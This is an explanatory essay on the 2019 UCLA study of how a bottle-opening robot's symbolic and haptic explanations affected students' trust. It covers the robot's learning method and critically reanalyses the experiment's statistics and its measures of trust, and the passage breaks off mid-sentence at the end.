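# "A tale of two explanations": Yixin Zhu and colleagues on robot explanation and human trust

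## The question the study asked, and what it meant by explanation and trust

*A tale of two explanations*, by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, is a study of how a robot's explanations of its own actions affect people's trust in it, published in *Science Robotics* in December 2019. The robot had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. A hundred and fifty students, in five groups, then watched videos of it at work. A baseline group saw only the video. The other groups also saw a live display of the robot's action steps (the symbolic explanation), a live display of the force on its gripper (the haptic explanation), both displays (the combined explanation), or a short text summary after the robot had finished. Students who saw the action steps, with or without the force display, reported more trust in the robot than the baseline group did. The force display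 alone and the text summary made no clear difference to reported trust.

The study came from the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning, and Autonomy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the research group of Song-Chun Zhu, a professor of computer science and statistics. Four graduate students, Mark Edmonds, Feng Gao, Hangxin Liu and Xu Xie, share first authorship. The three corresponding authors are Edmonds, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu. Yixin Zhu earned his doctorate under Song-Chun Zhu in 2018, was a postdoctoral scholar at UCLA at the time of the study, and is now an assistant professor at Peking University. Yixin Zhu's listed contributions are the robot platform, its code and the writing. Hongjing Lu, a UCLA professor of psychology and statistics, designed and ran the human experiment with Edmonds and other team members.

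Most of the study's funding came from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a four-year effort, launched in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems. DARPA wanted machine-learning models that were easier to explain and still performed well, so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. "Appropriately" here means that the user should know when to trust the system's decisions and when not to. Edmonds and colleagues asked the narrower question of which forms of explanation best foster trust, which leaves open whether that trust is warranted.

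### Planners, neural networks and a medicine bottle

"A tale of two explanations" starts from a split in robotics between symbolic planners and deep neural networks. A planner is a program that chooses actions by manipulating explicit symbols, so a robot that runs on one can usually list its steps in terms a person understands. But it struggles to show how a symbol such as "grasp" arises from raw sensor readings. Deep neural networks handle noisy readings well, but a person who inspects one finds numerical weights and no legible reasons. Researchers had made some progress on this problem, for instance with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced an output. Edmonds and colleagues judged that little work had combined the two approaches so that one machine could both handle the sensing and explain itself.

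Gunning and Aha recall that early symbolic AI systems could print a trace of their inferences, but that a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to satisfy its users and the systems proved brittle in real conditions. The UCLA robot therefore combined a symbolic planner, which picks actions from a learned grammar of action sequences, with a haptic model, a neural network that predicts the next action from what the gripper senses.

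The project therefore aimed both to find out what makes a robot succeed at a complicated manipulation and to build an explainer whose account of the robot's behaviour fosters trust. Edmonds and colleagues measured the two separately, performance by how often the robot opened the bottles and explanation by how the students responded. Gunning and Aha had noted an apparent tension in machine learning, where the best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain. Separate measurements let Edmonds and colleagues ask whether, in a single robot, the component that helps it succeed also supplies the display that gains people's trust.

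It was obvious how to measure the performer's success, but not the explainer's. Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, an overview in the same issue of the journal, noted that the field had no common way to measure whether an explainable system is easier for its users to understand than an ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues chose trust as the outcome themselves, though it fitted their funder's interests.

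A safety cap suits both aims because the key action is hard to see. To open a push-and-twist bottle, a person must press the cap down before turning it; other caps need a pinch at particular points. On video, pressing a cap looks much like resting a hand on it. A robot that learned from video alone would miss this step, so the human demonstrators wore a glove with force sensors. People watching the robot have the same difficulty. If the cap turns but the bottle stays shut, they can see little that explains why. An explanation can therefore add to what they see, which it would hardly do if the robot were stacking blocks.

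Both the haptic display and the symbolic explanation reveal the hidden force. The planner's vocabulary includes "push" and "pinch", so a viewer of the symbolic explanation also learns that the robot pressed the cap, though not how hard. Any difference in trust between the two displays therefore has to come from something other than only one of them revealing that the robot pressed the cap.

### Functional and mechanistic explanation

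People can explain the same event in quite different ways. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use the example of a beeping alarm clock in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. One explanation is that a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer. This is mechanistic, because it cites parts, processes and immediate causes. The clock also beeps to wake its owner, which is a functional explanation because it cites a purpose. Both explanations are ultimately causal, but the cause is implicit in the functional one. Roughly, the clock beeps as it does because beeping wakes people.

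Edmonds and colleagues drew the same distinction from the psychology of explanation. Functional explanations describe "the effects or goals of actions", while mechanistic ones treat behaviour as a process. They classed the haptic explanation as functional and the symbolic explanation as mechanistic. Neither label fits well, and calling the haptic explanation functional is harder to defend.

The haptic display colours the gripper from green, for no force, to red, for high force. A viewer who sees the palm turn red learns that the robot is pressing hard. The colour doesn't show that it presses *in order to* release the lock. The phrase "effects or goals" conflates the two, but an effect need not be a goal. An alarm clock drains its battery, but that isn't what the clock is for. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report experiments in which adults accepted a functional explanation of a feature only if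 they also believed that the thing would probably have lacked the feature if the feature had not served that function. A force reading does not supply that belief. A viewer who knows safety caps can supply it unaided, but then the explanation comes from the viewer rather than the display.

The haptic display is arguably the more mechanistic of the two, because the forces it shows are among the inputs the haptic model uses to predict the next action. They are part of the immediate cause of what the robot does next, like the closing of the circuit in the clock.

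Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that people call mechanistic. An etiological explanation gives the chain of events that led to a result, such as a river wearing away rock to form the Grand Canyon. A constitutive explanation gives the working parts. For example, a clock ticks because a motor turns a gear that moves the hands. The robot's list of steps, "approach, grasp, push, twist, pull", is a reasonable etiological explanation of how the bottle came open but a poor constitutive explanation of the robot. It includes none of the robot's working parts and doesn't show what in the learned grammar or the sensor readings led the robot to push rather than pinch.

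The symbolic explanation could also be read more harshly, as little more than description. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) distinguish a "descriptive" mode of explanation, which only rephrases what an observer has already seen, such as saying that a car stopped because it ground to a halt. Much of the symbolic explanation comes close to this, since a viewer can see the gripper approach and grasp without a caption. There are two reasons not to dismiss it as captioning. The viewer cannot see the push, and the steps came from the planner that was choosing them, not from an onlooker who labelled the video afterwards. "Mechanistic" is defensible in that thin sense, but the explanation falls well short of what the word has come to mean in research on neural networks. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory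 Strategy for XAI*, ties it to identifying the mechanisms that drive a system's decisions. Explaining this robot that way would require showing the internal workings of the haptic model, which neither display does.

The labels affect what readers can conclude from the results. If the symbolic explanation represented mechanistic explanation in general, its success would suggest that people trust machines whose workings they can see. Joo and colleagues did find a preference for explanations of inner workings. In two experiments with a hundred adults each, people preferred constitutive questions and explanations to etiological ones, for animals, artefacts and natural phenomena alike. But the robot's list of steps is etiological, the kind those adults liked less, so this preference cannot easily account for the symbolic explanation's success.

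The force display's weak effect also doesn't count against functional explanation, because no group received a plain statement of what a given action was for. Such statements may have mattered. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 382 people to judge explanations of how vehicles behaved in 14 driving scenarios, and found that the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how far it seemed to appeal to purpose. The UCLA team's wider plans for the DARPA programme, as Gunning and Aha describe them, included "utility explanations" of why a system made certain decisions, but the bottle experiment did not try one. The overall purpose needed no explaining, since every participant could see that the robot was trying to open a bottle, but no explanation stated the purpose of the single steps, especially the push.

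### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Edmonds and colleagues considered only cognitive trust, a belief about an agent that rests on "good rational reasons". They took the phrase from *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985), in which the sociologists Lewis and Weigert contrasted cognitive trust with emotional trust, which rests on attachment and is strongest among family and close friends. People who barely know each other rely more on cognitive trust. For example, a customer will buy an appliance from a stranger because a company stands behind the warranty. Edmonds and colleagues treated trust in machines as cognitive, which seems right for a robot that students saw for a few minutes on a screen.

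In practice, the study measured a still narrower concept of trust. Each student rated from 0 to 100 how far they would "trust/believe" that the robot has the ability to open a medicine bottle, which is a judgement of competence at one task. In *What would make you trust a robot?*, Grossman quotes Lu explaining that the team had begun with the earliest stage of trust, "I trust you to do X", which depends on competence and predictability. In their own article in Smithsonian magazine, *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, Edmonds and Yixin Zhu named the move from there to "I trust the robot" as a challenge for later research.

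Lewis and Weigert would probably have hesitated to call the result trust. They held that knowledge alone never produces trust, which begins when a person stops wanting further evidence. They wrote that cognitive trust without any feeling is only cold prediction or calculated risk. Yet the study's other measure of trust was prediction accuracy, the share of the robot's next actions that a student guessed correctly. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that people trust a robot more when it is more predictable. That is often true, but a student could also learn to predict accurately the actions of a robot that fumbles the cap every time.

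Reliance is different from trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of letting a machine do the job or acting on its output. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine but doesn't guarantee that they will, since an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on. The students in the bottle study had no occasion to rely on the robot, because they didn't hand any task over to it. They also had nothing to lose if it failed, so the study lacked the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition.

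People's ratings of their trust in a robot can differ from how much they rely on it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave participants their own task to do while they supervised a robot. In the first trials, those who had received an explanation of the robot's behaviour concentrated more on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference faded after several trials. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. A trust rating like the one in the bottle study might therefore miss a change in how people treat a robot, or record a change that would never affect what they do.

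Trustworthiness, finally, is a property of the robot, not of the person watching it. Here it means how reliably the robot opens bottles. The team sometimes blurred this distinction in public. In a 2019 press release from the UCLA Samueli engineering school, *In Robots We Trust?*, Edmonds said that explanation would let robots "become more trustworthy to the human mind", meaning that people would trust them more. In the experiment, every group watched recordings of the same robot performances, both successes and failures, so an explanation that raised trust ratings did so for a robot no more reliable than the one the baseline group saw.

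## How the robot learned to open bottles and produce explanations

The robot in the videos was a Baxter, a research robot with a gripper on each of its two arms. The team built both the robot's haptic model and its symbolic planner from 64 human demonstrations.

### Demonstrations recorded with a glove

The demonstrator's glove recorded how the hand moved and how hard it pressed. Liu, Xie and colleagues describe its design in *A Glove-based System for Studying Hand-Object Manipulation*. Fifteen motion sensors on the palm, fingers and thumb track the hand's pose. To measure force, the glove uses 26 patches of a film whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, with two on the thumb and each finger and a grid of 16 on the palm. The patches measure only pressure straight into the surface, not sideways force, so the glove records a twist mainly as movement.

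A motion-capture system tracked the wrist, the bottle and the cap. The team then manually divided each demonstration into labelled actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist".

*Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) lists 29 demonstrations for a bottle with no lock, 23 for a push-twist bottle and 12 for a pinch-twist bottle. The team had collected this data for an earlier version of the robot, described in *Feeling the Force* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2017), with about ten trials for each way of gripping a bottle. The counts differ because some bottles have more natural ways of being opened. A person can open the unlocked bottle with a plain twist, a push-twist or a pinch-twist, and the push-twist bottle with the palm or the fingers, but the pinch-twist bottle allows only one method. Pinching was therefore rare in the data, and this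 later hurt the robot's performance.

### The haptic model

The glove recorded the actions of a human hand, which the robot doesn't have. The robot's grippers could detect only whether they were touching something, so the force readings came from sensors in its wrists. The haptic model received four numbers from the robot, one for the gripper's position and three for force. For the human hand it had 80, with 26 for force and 54 for pose. A rule about when to start twisting that was learned from the human data therefore can't be applied directly to the robot.

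Edmonds and colleagues bridged the gap with three connected neural networks. An autoencoder compresses the 80 human numbers to eight, then reconstructs the 80 from them. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the eight numbers have kept most of the information.

A mapping network converts the robot's four numbers into the same eight-number form. To train it, the team had the robot perform actions under supervision, kept the readings from those that ended correctly, and paired them with human demonstrations of the same action. For example, the network learned to turn the readings from a successful robot push into roughly the eight numbers that the autoencoder produces for a human push.

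The last network, a classifier, takes the eight numbers and the current action and gives a probability for each of ten possible next actions. It learned from the demonstrations, with the human's next action as the correct answer. The team trained the mapping and the classifier together to minimize the sum of two errors. The first was the squared distance between the robot's eight numbers and the human's, and the second was a penalty that grew as the classifier gave less probability to the human's next action.

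In Smithsonian magazine, Edmonds and Yixin Zhu wrote that the model lets the robot "imagine" itself as the demonstrator. The classifier has learned only from human hands, so the robot has to describe its own state as if it were a hand's. It can then look up what a person would have done next. The translation loses detail because four numbers cannot reproduce what 26 patches recorded. The robot can tolerate some loss of detail because it needs to have the same effect on the cap, not spread its force as five fingers would.

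The haptic model uses only the name of the latest action and the readings from the end of it. It therefore can't distinguish between two moments when these inputs match, even if the robot has already unlocked the cap in only one of them.

### The symbolic planner

The symbolic planner supplies the missing history. It treats each action as a word and each demonstration as a sentence, and it learns a grammar for those sentences. Some rules in the grammar break a part of the task into smaller parts in a fixed order. Others list alternatives, such as push or pinch, with a probability for each.

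Many grammars could account for 64 sentences. One could simply memorise them all, while another could allow any action in any order. The learning algorithm looks for a grammar $G$ with a high probability given the demonstrations $X$:

$$p(G \mid X) \propto e^{-\alpha \lVert G \rVert} \prod_i p(x_i \mid G)$$

Here $x_i$ is a single demonstration, $\lVert G \rVert$ is the size of the grammar and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the weight given to size. The product is large when the grammar makes the observed sequences likely, so it penalises grammars that allow any sequence. The exponential term shrinks as the grammar grows, which discourages memorising the demonstrations. The algorithm builds the grammar greedily, one fragment at a time. The fragments can recombine, so the grammar can generate action sequences that no demonstrator performed.

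To choose the next action $a_{t+1}$, the planner divides one prefix probability by another:

$$p(a_{t+1} \mid a_{0:t}, G) = \frac{p(a_{0:t+1} \mid G)}{p(a_{0:t} \mid G)}$$

The denominator is the probability that a sequence from the grammar begins with the actions taken so far. The numerator is the probability that it begins with those actions followed by the candidate. Suppose every sequence starts with a grasp, 60% continue with a push and 40% with a pinch, and a twist always comes third. After the grasp, a push has probability 0.6/1, or 0.6. After "grasp, push", a twist has probability 0.6/0.6, or 1.

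When the planner worked alone, it chose each action at random according to these probabilities, because always taking the most likely action would have left it no flexibility. But the planner receives no touch data from the cap, so its probability of pushing or pinching is the same for every bottle.

### Combining the grammar with touch

The generalized Earley parser (GEP) combines the two models. Qi, Jia and Zhu (2018), in *Generalized Earley Parser*, designed it to label recordings, such as a video of someone doing household tasks, and to predict what the person would do next. The GEP searches only among label sequences that a grammar allows and finds the one that best fits the data. Labeling every frame separately and then checking the result against the grammar would be simpler, but the labels often form a sequence that the grammar forbids.

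The parser keeps a running score for each candidate sequence. When a new reading arrives, a sequence such as "grasp, pinch" can fit the data so far either because the pinch was already under way or because it began with this reading, after a grasp. The parser adds the scores for the two cases and multiplies the sum by the probability that the reading shows a pinch. In the robot's version, the score for the case where the pinch has just begun is first multiplied by the grammar's probability of a pinch after a grasp.

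Edmonds and colleagues illustrate the method with a small example, whose numbers also appear in Edmonds's 2021 dissertation, *Learning How and Why*. The example uses the grammar above, with probability 0.6 for a push and 0.4 for a pinch. Each of the six sensor readings gives probability 0.6 to one action and 0.1 to each of the other four.

| Reading | Action the sensors favour | "grasp, push" | "grasp, pinch" | "grasp, push, twist" | "grasp, pinch, twist" |
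|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grasp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | grasp | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | pinch | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 4 | pinch | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 5 | twist | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 6 | twist | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

After the second reading, "grasp, push" is ahead, only because the grammar makes a push more likely. The third reading points to a pinch, which is enough to outweigh the higher probability the grammar gives a push. At that point the score for "grasp" alone is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so "grasp, pinch" scores 0.6 × (0.024 + 0.4 × 0.36), or 0.101, and "grasp, push" scores 0.1 × (0.036 + 0.6 × 0.36), or 0.025. By the end, "grasp, pinch, twist" scores 0.033 and "grasp, push, twist" scores 0.003. (The figure's caption gives the winner as "grasp, pinch, pull", but the table of scores and the search tree both have "twist".)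 Adding a pull to the winning sequence lowers its score to 0.005, since no reading suggests a pull.

The parser expands the most promising beginning first and stops when a finished candidate scores higher than everything still unexplored, so it doesn't have to score every sequence in the grammar. Here it extends "grasp, pinch", briefly tries "grasp, push", and returns to "grasp, pinch" when the continuations of the push score poorly.

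A program labelling a video can only infer what the person did, but a robot has a record of its own actions. Edmonds and colleagues therefore changed the parser so that, after each action, it replaces the probabilities for that step with 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. This rules out every sequence that conflicts with what the robot has done.

Suppose the robot has just grasped the cap, and the haptic model gives 0.6 to a pinch and 0.1 to a push. With the grammar above, a pinch scores 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and a push scores 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, so the robot pinches. It then reads its sensors again and repeats these steps until the bottle is open or it reaches a step limit. Before the first action it has no touch readings, so the parser gives every action the same haptic probability and the choice depends only on the grammar. The robot is certain which actions it has taken, but not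 whether they worked. If a push failed to release the lock, the robot can detect this only from the next force reading.

### How often the robot opened the bottles

The team tested the GEP, the symbolic planner alone and the haptic model alone on five bottles, with 31 attempts per bottle for each method. Three of the bottles had been used in the demonstrations. Of the two new ones, one had no lock and the other had a push-twist lock, and they produced clearly different force readings.

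The GEP did best on every bottle. Across all five, it succeeded significantly more often than the symbolic planner (P = 0.0015) and the haptic model (P < 0.001). The planner and the haptic model did not differ significantly (P = 0.72). This matters for the study's later claim that the parts of the robot that contribute most to its performance are not the parts that gain the most trust. The robot tests show that each part adds something to the other, but not that touch contributes more than the grammar overall.

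Which model did better varied with the bottle. The haptic model beat the planner on the pinch-twist bottle, where the grammar's odds are least helpful, while the planner did slightly better on the unlocked bottle from the demonstrations. On the new bottles, the planner did about as well as on similar familiar ones, but the haptic model did much worse. This makes sense, because a new cap changes how the task feels but not the order of the steps. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. With 31 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points, and Edmonds and colleagues report no significance tests for single bottles. Neither new bottle had a pinch-twist lock, so the tests don't show whether the robot could open an unfamiliar cap of the hardest type.

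Edmonds and colleagues published the 2019 success rates for each bottle only as a chart. Exact figures exist for the 2017 system, which used the same general approach but a different haptic model. The 2017 system also combined the two parts more simply, by multiplying their probabilities for the next action. The two studies numbered their bottles differently, so bottle 2 is pinch-twist in the 2017 study and push-twist in the 2019 study.

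| Bottle in the 2017 study | Grammar and haptics | Grammar alone | Haptics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock (bottle 5) | 78% | 65% | 22% |
| Push-twist (bottle 3) | 83% | 39% | 35% |
| Pinch-twist (bottle 2) | 35% | 11% | 12% |
| Push-twist, new (bottle 1) | 61% | 30% | 17% |
| Push-twist, new (bottle 4) | 93% | 57% | 43% |

The team tested each bottle about 60 times across the three methods, or roughly 20 times per method, so the gap between 11% and 12% is too small to be meaningful. The advantage of combining the models is much larger and appears on all five bottles.

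These rates count every attempt that opened the bottle. On bottle 3, the combined system matched a human demonstration exactly in only 17% of attempts, and in another 65% it opened the bottle after at least one extra or wrong action. A robot that works this way can open a bottle without correctly identifying the lock at the start.

The 2017 system could perform the pinch needed for the pinch-twist bottle but seldom chose it at the right moment. Before touching a bottle, the robot had no information about its cap, so it drew its first action after the approach from the grammar. Because pinches were rare in the demonstrations, it chose one only about 15% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report that it opened the bottle every time it pinched first. They suggested a grammar that takes the type of bottle into account.

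### What the robot could not learn

The team designed each of the robot's basic actions, such as pushing, by hand, so the robot only had to learn when to use them. They also assumed that every human action had an equivalent robot action, and in the 2017 study they matched the two by hand. In the supplement, Edmonds and colleagues argue that these simplifications don't affect the trust experiment. That seems right, since the students judged recordings of the finished robot. But the robot learned only part of its skill from the 64 demonstrations, because the team had already built in much of it.

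The gripper also doesn't match the human hand exactly. It can turn further than a human wrist, so it may need only one twist where a person needs two. The 2017 robot could not adjust how far it turned. The team cited this as a reason for its uneven results on the three push-twist bottles, one of which needed at least two push-twists.

The grammar lets the robot put known actions in a new order but not discover new ones. In one proposed remedy, which *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) calls mirroring, a robot uses a physics simulation to look for actions that produce the same effect as the human's, even if they look different. The bottle-opening robot did not use mirroring.

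### Where the explanations came from

The symbolic explanation shows the planner's sequence of actions as the robot carries them out. For the haptic explanation, the team used pure red for the largest force in the human demonstrations. The colour appears on the palm of the gripper, although the force is measured at the wrist. The display leaves out the eight-number translation and the action the model predicts.

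The paper calls the people who saw the combined explanation the GEP group, but they did not see the GEP's scores. In the worked example, such a viewer would see the steps "grasp, pinch, twist" and a changing colour. They would not learn that the robot pinched because the force readings outweighed the grammar, which had favoured a push. Edmonds and colleagues also point out that other planners and haptic models could produce similar displays.

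The researchers wrote the text summary based on the robot's action plan, wording it as if the robot were speaking. One version explains a success with the words "I pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice". In their Smithsonian magazine article, Edmonds and Yixin Zhu wrote that the robot gave each group its explanation, and they listed the text summary among those explanations. The original paper, however, states that language-generation software could have produced such summaries, but that the robot's own models did not.

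## The trust experiment and what its numbers support

Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students from UCLA's psychology subject pool, gave them course credit, and randomly assigned them to the five groups. They excluded 13 who failed a recognition test on the haptic display, which left 150 students with a mean age of 20.7. The reported statistics imply 30 in each group.

Edmonds and colleagues do not say which groups the 13 came from. If only students who saw the haptic display took the test, only the haptic and combined groups lost their least attentive members, which could have raised those groups' prediction scores. This problem does not affect the comparison between the symbolic and baseline groups, since neither saw the haptic display.

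Each student watched two videos of the robot working on the same bottle, with their group's explanation if it had one. The robot opened the bottle in one video and failed in the other, and the order varied from student to student. Everyone then gave a trust rating.

The prediction test came next, and no group saw an explanation during it. The students watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle in a series of clips, each starting from the beginning and ending one action later than the one before. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from eight options: push, pinch, pull, twist, grasp or ungrasp the cap, move the left arm into position, or do nothing. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

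### What the students answered

In their supplement, Edmonds and colleagues give each group's averages and standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual answers spread.

| Group | Mean trust rating (standard deviation) | Mean prediction accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.7 (16.8) | 48.1% (17.6) |
| Combined | 82.6 (17.5) | 64.4% (20.2) |
| Symbolic | 81.9 (17.4) | 64.1% (22.8) |
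| Haptic | 75.7 (16.2) | 54.1% (23.1) |
| Text summary | 70.1 (22.7) | 59.3% (21.8) |

The team first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. The five groups differed in both trust (P = 0.026) and prediction accuracy (P = 0.017). P is the probability of differences at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and the team treated values below 0.05 as significant.

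They then compared the groups in pairs. The exact P values in the table below are the ones they reported. They described the other differences only as not significant, so the values marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The same method reproduces their reported test statistics to within about 0.01.

| Comparison | Gap in trust rating | P | Gap in prediction accuracy (percentage points) | P |
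|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined minus baseline | 10.9 | 0.019 | 16.3 | 0.002 |
| Symbolic minus baseline | 10.2 | 0.027 | 16.0 | 0.004 |
| Haptic minus baseline | 4.0 | about 0.36 | 6.0 | about 0.27 |
| Text minus baseline | −1.6 | about 0.76 | 11.2 | 0.036 |
| Combined minus text | 12.5 | 0.022 | 5.1 | about 0.36 |
| Symbolic minus text | 11.8 | 0.030 | 4.8 | about 0.42 |
| Haptic minus text | 5.6 | about 0.28 | −5.2 | about 0.38 |
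| Combined minus haptic | 6.9 | about 0.12 | 10.3 | about 0.08 |
| Symbolic minus haptic | 6.2 | about 0.17 | 10.0 | about 0.10 |
| Combined minus symbolic | 0.7 | about 0.88 | 0.3 | about 0.96 |

Edmonds and colleagues concluded that people "appear to need real-time, symbolic explanations" to trust machines that perform complex, multi-step tasks. They suggested that a live list of steps gives viewers the sense that the robot is making rational decisions, while force readings may be too tedious to do so. They did not ask viewers about either impression. Edmonds repeated the statistics and the conclusion in his 2021 dissertation.

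Students who saw no explanation rated their trust at 71.7 out of 100, and the best display added about 11 points, so it is too strong to say that people need an explanation to trust the robot.

### Whether the action steps raised trust

Five groups make ten pairs, and the more pairs a team compares, the more likely one difference is to look significant by chance. Edmonds and colleagues report no correction for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005. None of the four significant trust differences would remain significant at that threshold, since their smallest P value is 0.019. The prediction gains of the combined and symbolic groups would remain significant, but the text group's would not.

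The differences in trust ratings are also not significant under Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing every pair of groups that is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Tukey's test would require a gap of about 13.3 points, and the largest gap is 12.5. Counting only the four comparisons with the baseline group raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0125, but the p-value of 0.019 is still above it.

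Comparing one pair of groups at a time, however, is a weak way to use these data. The four groups other than the text group cover every combination of the two displays (neither, action steps only, force only, and both), so all 60 students who saw the action steps can be compared with the 60 who did not. By this calculation, which the team did not report, those who saw the action steps averaged 82.3 and the others 73.7, a difference of 8.6 points with a P value of about 0.008. The same comparison for the force display gives 79.2 and 76.8, with a P value of about 0.46.

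The P value from this analysis calls for some caution if the reader chose the analysis after seeing the results. But the analysis follows naturally from the design, and it gives stronger evidence that the action steps had an effect than the team's pairwise tests do. The steps probably raised the ratings, but the size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points to about 15.

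### What the haptic and text groups can show

The evidence that the force display failed is weaker than the evidence that the action steps worked. Edmonds and colleagues wrote that explanations based only on haptic signals "are not effective ways to gain human trust" because the haptic group's ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline group's. But the haptic group's ratings also did not differ significantly from the symbolic group's (t is about 1.4, and significance requires roughly 2) or the combined group's (t is about 1.6). The haptic average falls between the baseline and symbolic averages, and we cannot tell from these data whether haptic explanations earn about as much trust as the baseline or as symbolic explanations.

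The groups were too small to show whether the force display raised trust. With 30 students in each group and ratings this widely spread, a comparison of the haptic and baseline groups would need a true difference of about 12 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The observed difference was 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 13, so the force display may have had no effect or may have worked as well as the action steps. Pooling the groups doesn't resolve this. The action steps then have a significant effect and the force display does not, but the 6.2-point difference between the two effects is not itself significant (P ≈ 0.17).

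The text summary's result surprised the team. Edmonds told Grossman that the summary explained the critical part of the task, so one might have thought it would be enough. The paper attributes the difference to detail and timing. The summary covered only the important actions and came after the robot had finished, whereas the symbolic display showed each step as it happened.

But the two explanations also differed in format and authorship. The researchers wrote the summary as a sentence, and the planner produced the other explanation as a list of labels. An example in the paper lists 14 steps, from "approach" to "pull", while the summary beside it mentions only pushes and twists. Only the summary stated outright why an attempt had succeeded or failed, and a plain account of a failure might lower a viewer's rating. No group saw the full list of steps after the robot had finished, or short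 sentences while it was working, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Live timing alone can't explain the result, because the force display was also live and had no clear effect.

### Whether the two measures captured trust

The trust rating came from a single question, which Edmonds and colleagues adopted from a questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). The original has 12 items, each answered on a seven-point scale, according to the entry *Trust in Automation* in the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University. The entry's reviewers criticise how Jian and colleagues developed the questionnaire, so a rating based on all 12 items would still have been open to question.

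Custom questions are common in research on trust in robots. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of such studies, found that 26.5% relied on them and 20.6% used validated tools. But Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that with a single question, researchers can't estimate how closely the answers track the concept they want to measure. With several questions, they can check whether the answers agree with one another.

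Students may also have interpreted "ability" differently when they rated the robot's "ability" to open a bottle, just after watching it succeed once and fail once. A student could reasonably answer 100 if the word meant that the robot can do it at all, but might answer 50 if it meant that the robot would manage it next time. Some of the gap between groups could reflect how students understood the question. For instance, a list of sensible steps might suggest that the robot knows how to open the bottle, even if it sometimes fails.

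Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects more broadly that ratings measure perceived trust rather than trust that people demonstrate through their actions. The prediction test measured students' behavior, but it did not measure their trust.

Edmonds and colleagues called prediction accuracy their quantitative measure of trust, citing Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), a paper on trust among software agents. But Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a mental state and a kind of bet. They calculate its degree from cognitive ingredients, such as beliefs about the other agent's competence, to help decide whether to delegate a task. The quiz in the study scored how well students predicted the next action, which is different from what they believed about competence. In the evaluation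 framework of the DARPA programme that funded the study, as Gunning and Aha describe it, predicting a system's behaviour in new situations is part of the user's understanding of the system, and appropriate trust is a separate category.

The text group's results are also evidence against treating prediction accuracy as a measure of trust. These students predicted the robot's actions better than the baseline group by 11.2 percentage points, ranking third of the five groups, but their average trust rating was the lowest, slightly below the baseline group's. This evidence is tentative because the prediction gain is not statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction.

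A simpler reading of the prediction scores is that they measured how well each explanation taught the sequence of actions, which is useful to know but isn't trust. Apart from "nothing", all the answer options came from the planner's vocabulary, which the symbolic and combined groups had just seen matched to the robot's movements. In the paper's example, the robot repeats much the same cycle of grasping, pushing, twisting, letting go and moving back several times. Anyone who remembered the list would know that a push comes before the twist, even though the push is hard to see on video. Students in the baseline group had to work out for themselves what the researchers counted as a separate action. The text summary also mentioned the pushes, which may be why its readers did better too.

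Schuff and colleagues showed 200 online participants 20 decisions by a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its decisions on new sentences. Participants who reported more trust in the program predicted less accurately, after adjustment for other factors. Half of the 20 decisions were wrong, so perhaps those who trusted the program expected it to be right too often. A program that classifies reviews is very different from a robot that opens bottles, but the result undermines the assumption that better prediction generally means more trust.

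### Whether trust and performance come from different parts of the robot

The paper's other main conclusion, which concerns design, is that the parts of the robot that foster the most trust "do not necessarily correspond" to the parts that contribute most to its performance. Edmonds and colleagues argued that the haptic model plays an important role in opening difficult bottles, while the planner's live display does the most to gain trust. In Smithsonian magazine, Edmonds and Yixin Zhu called this the most interesting outcome of the research and stated it more strongly, writing that what makes robots perform well "is not the same as what makes people see ...".

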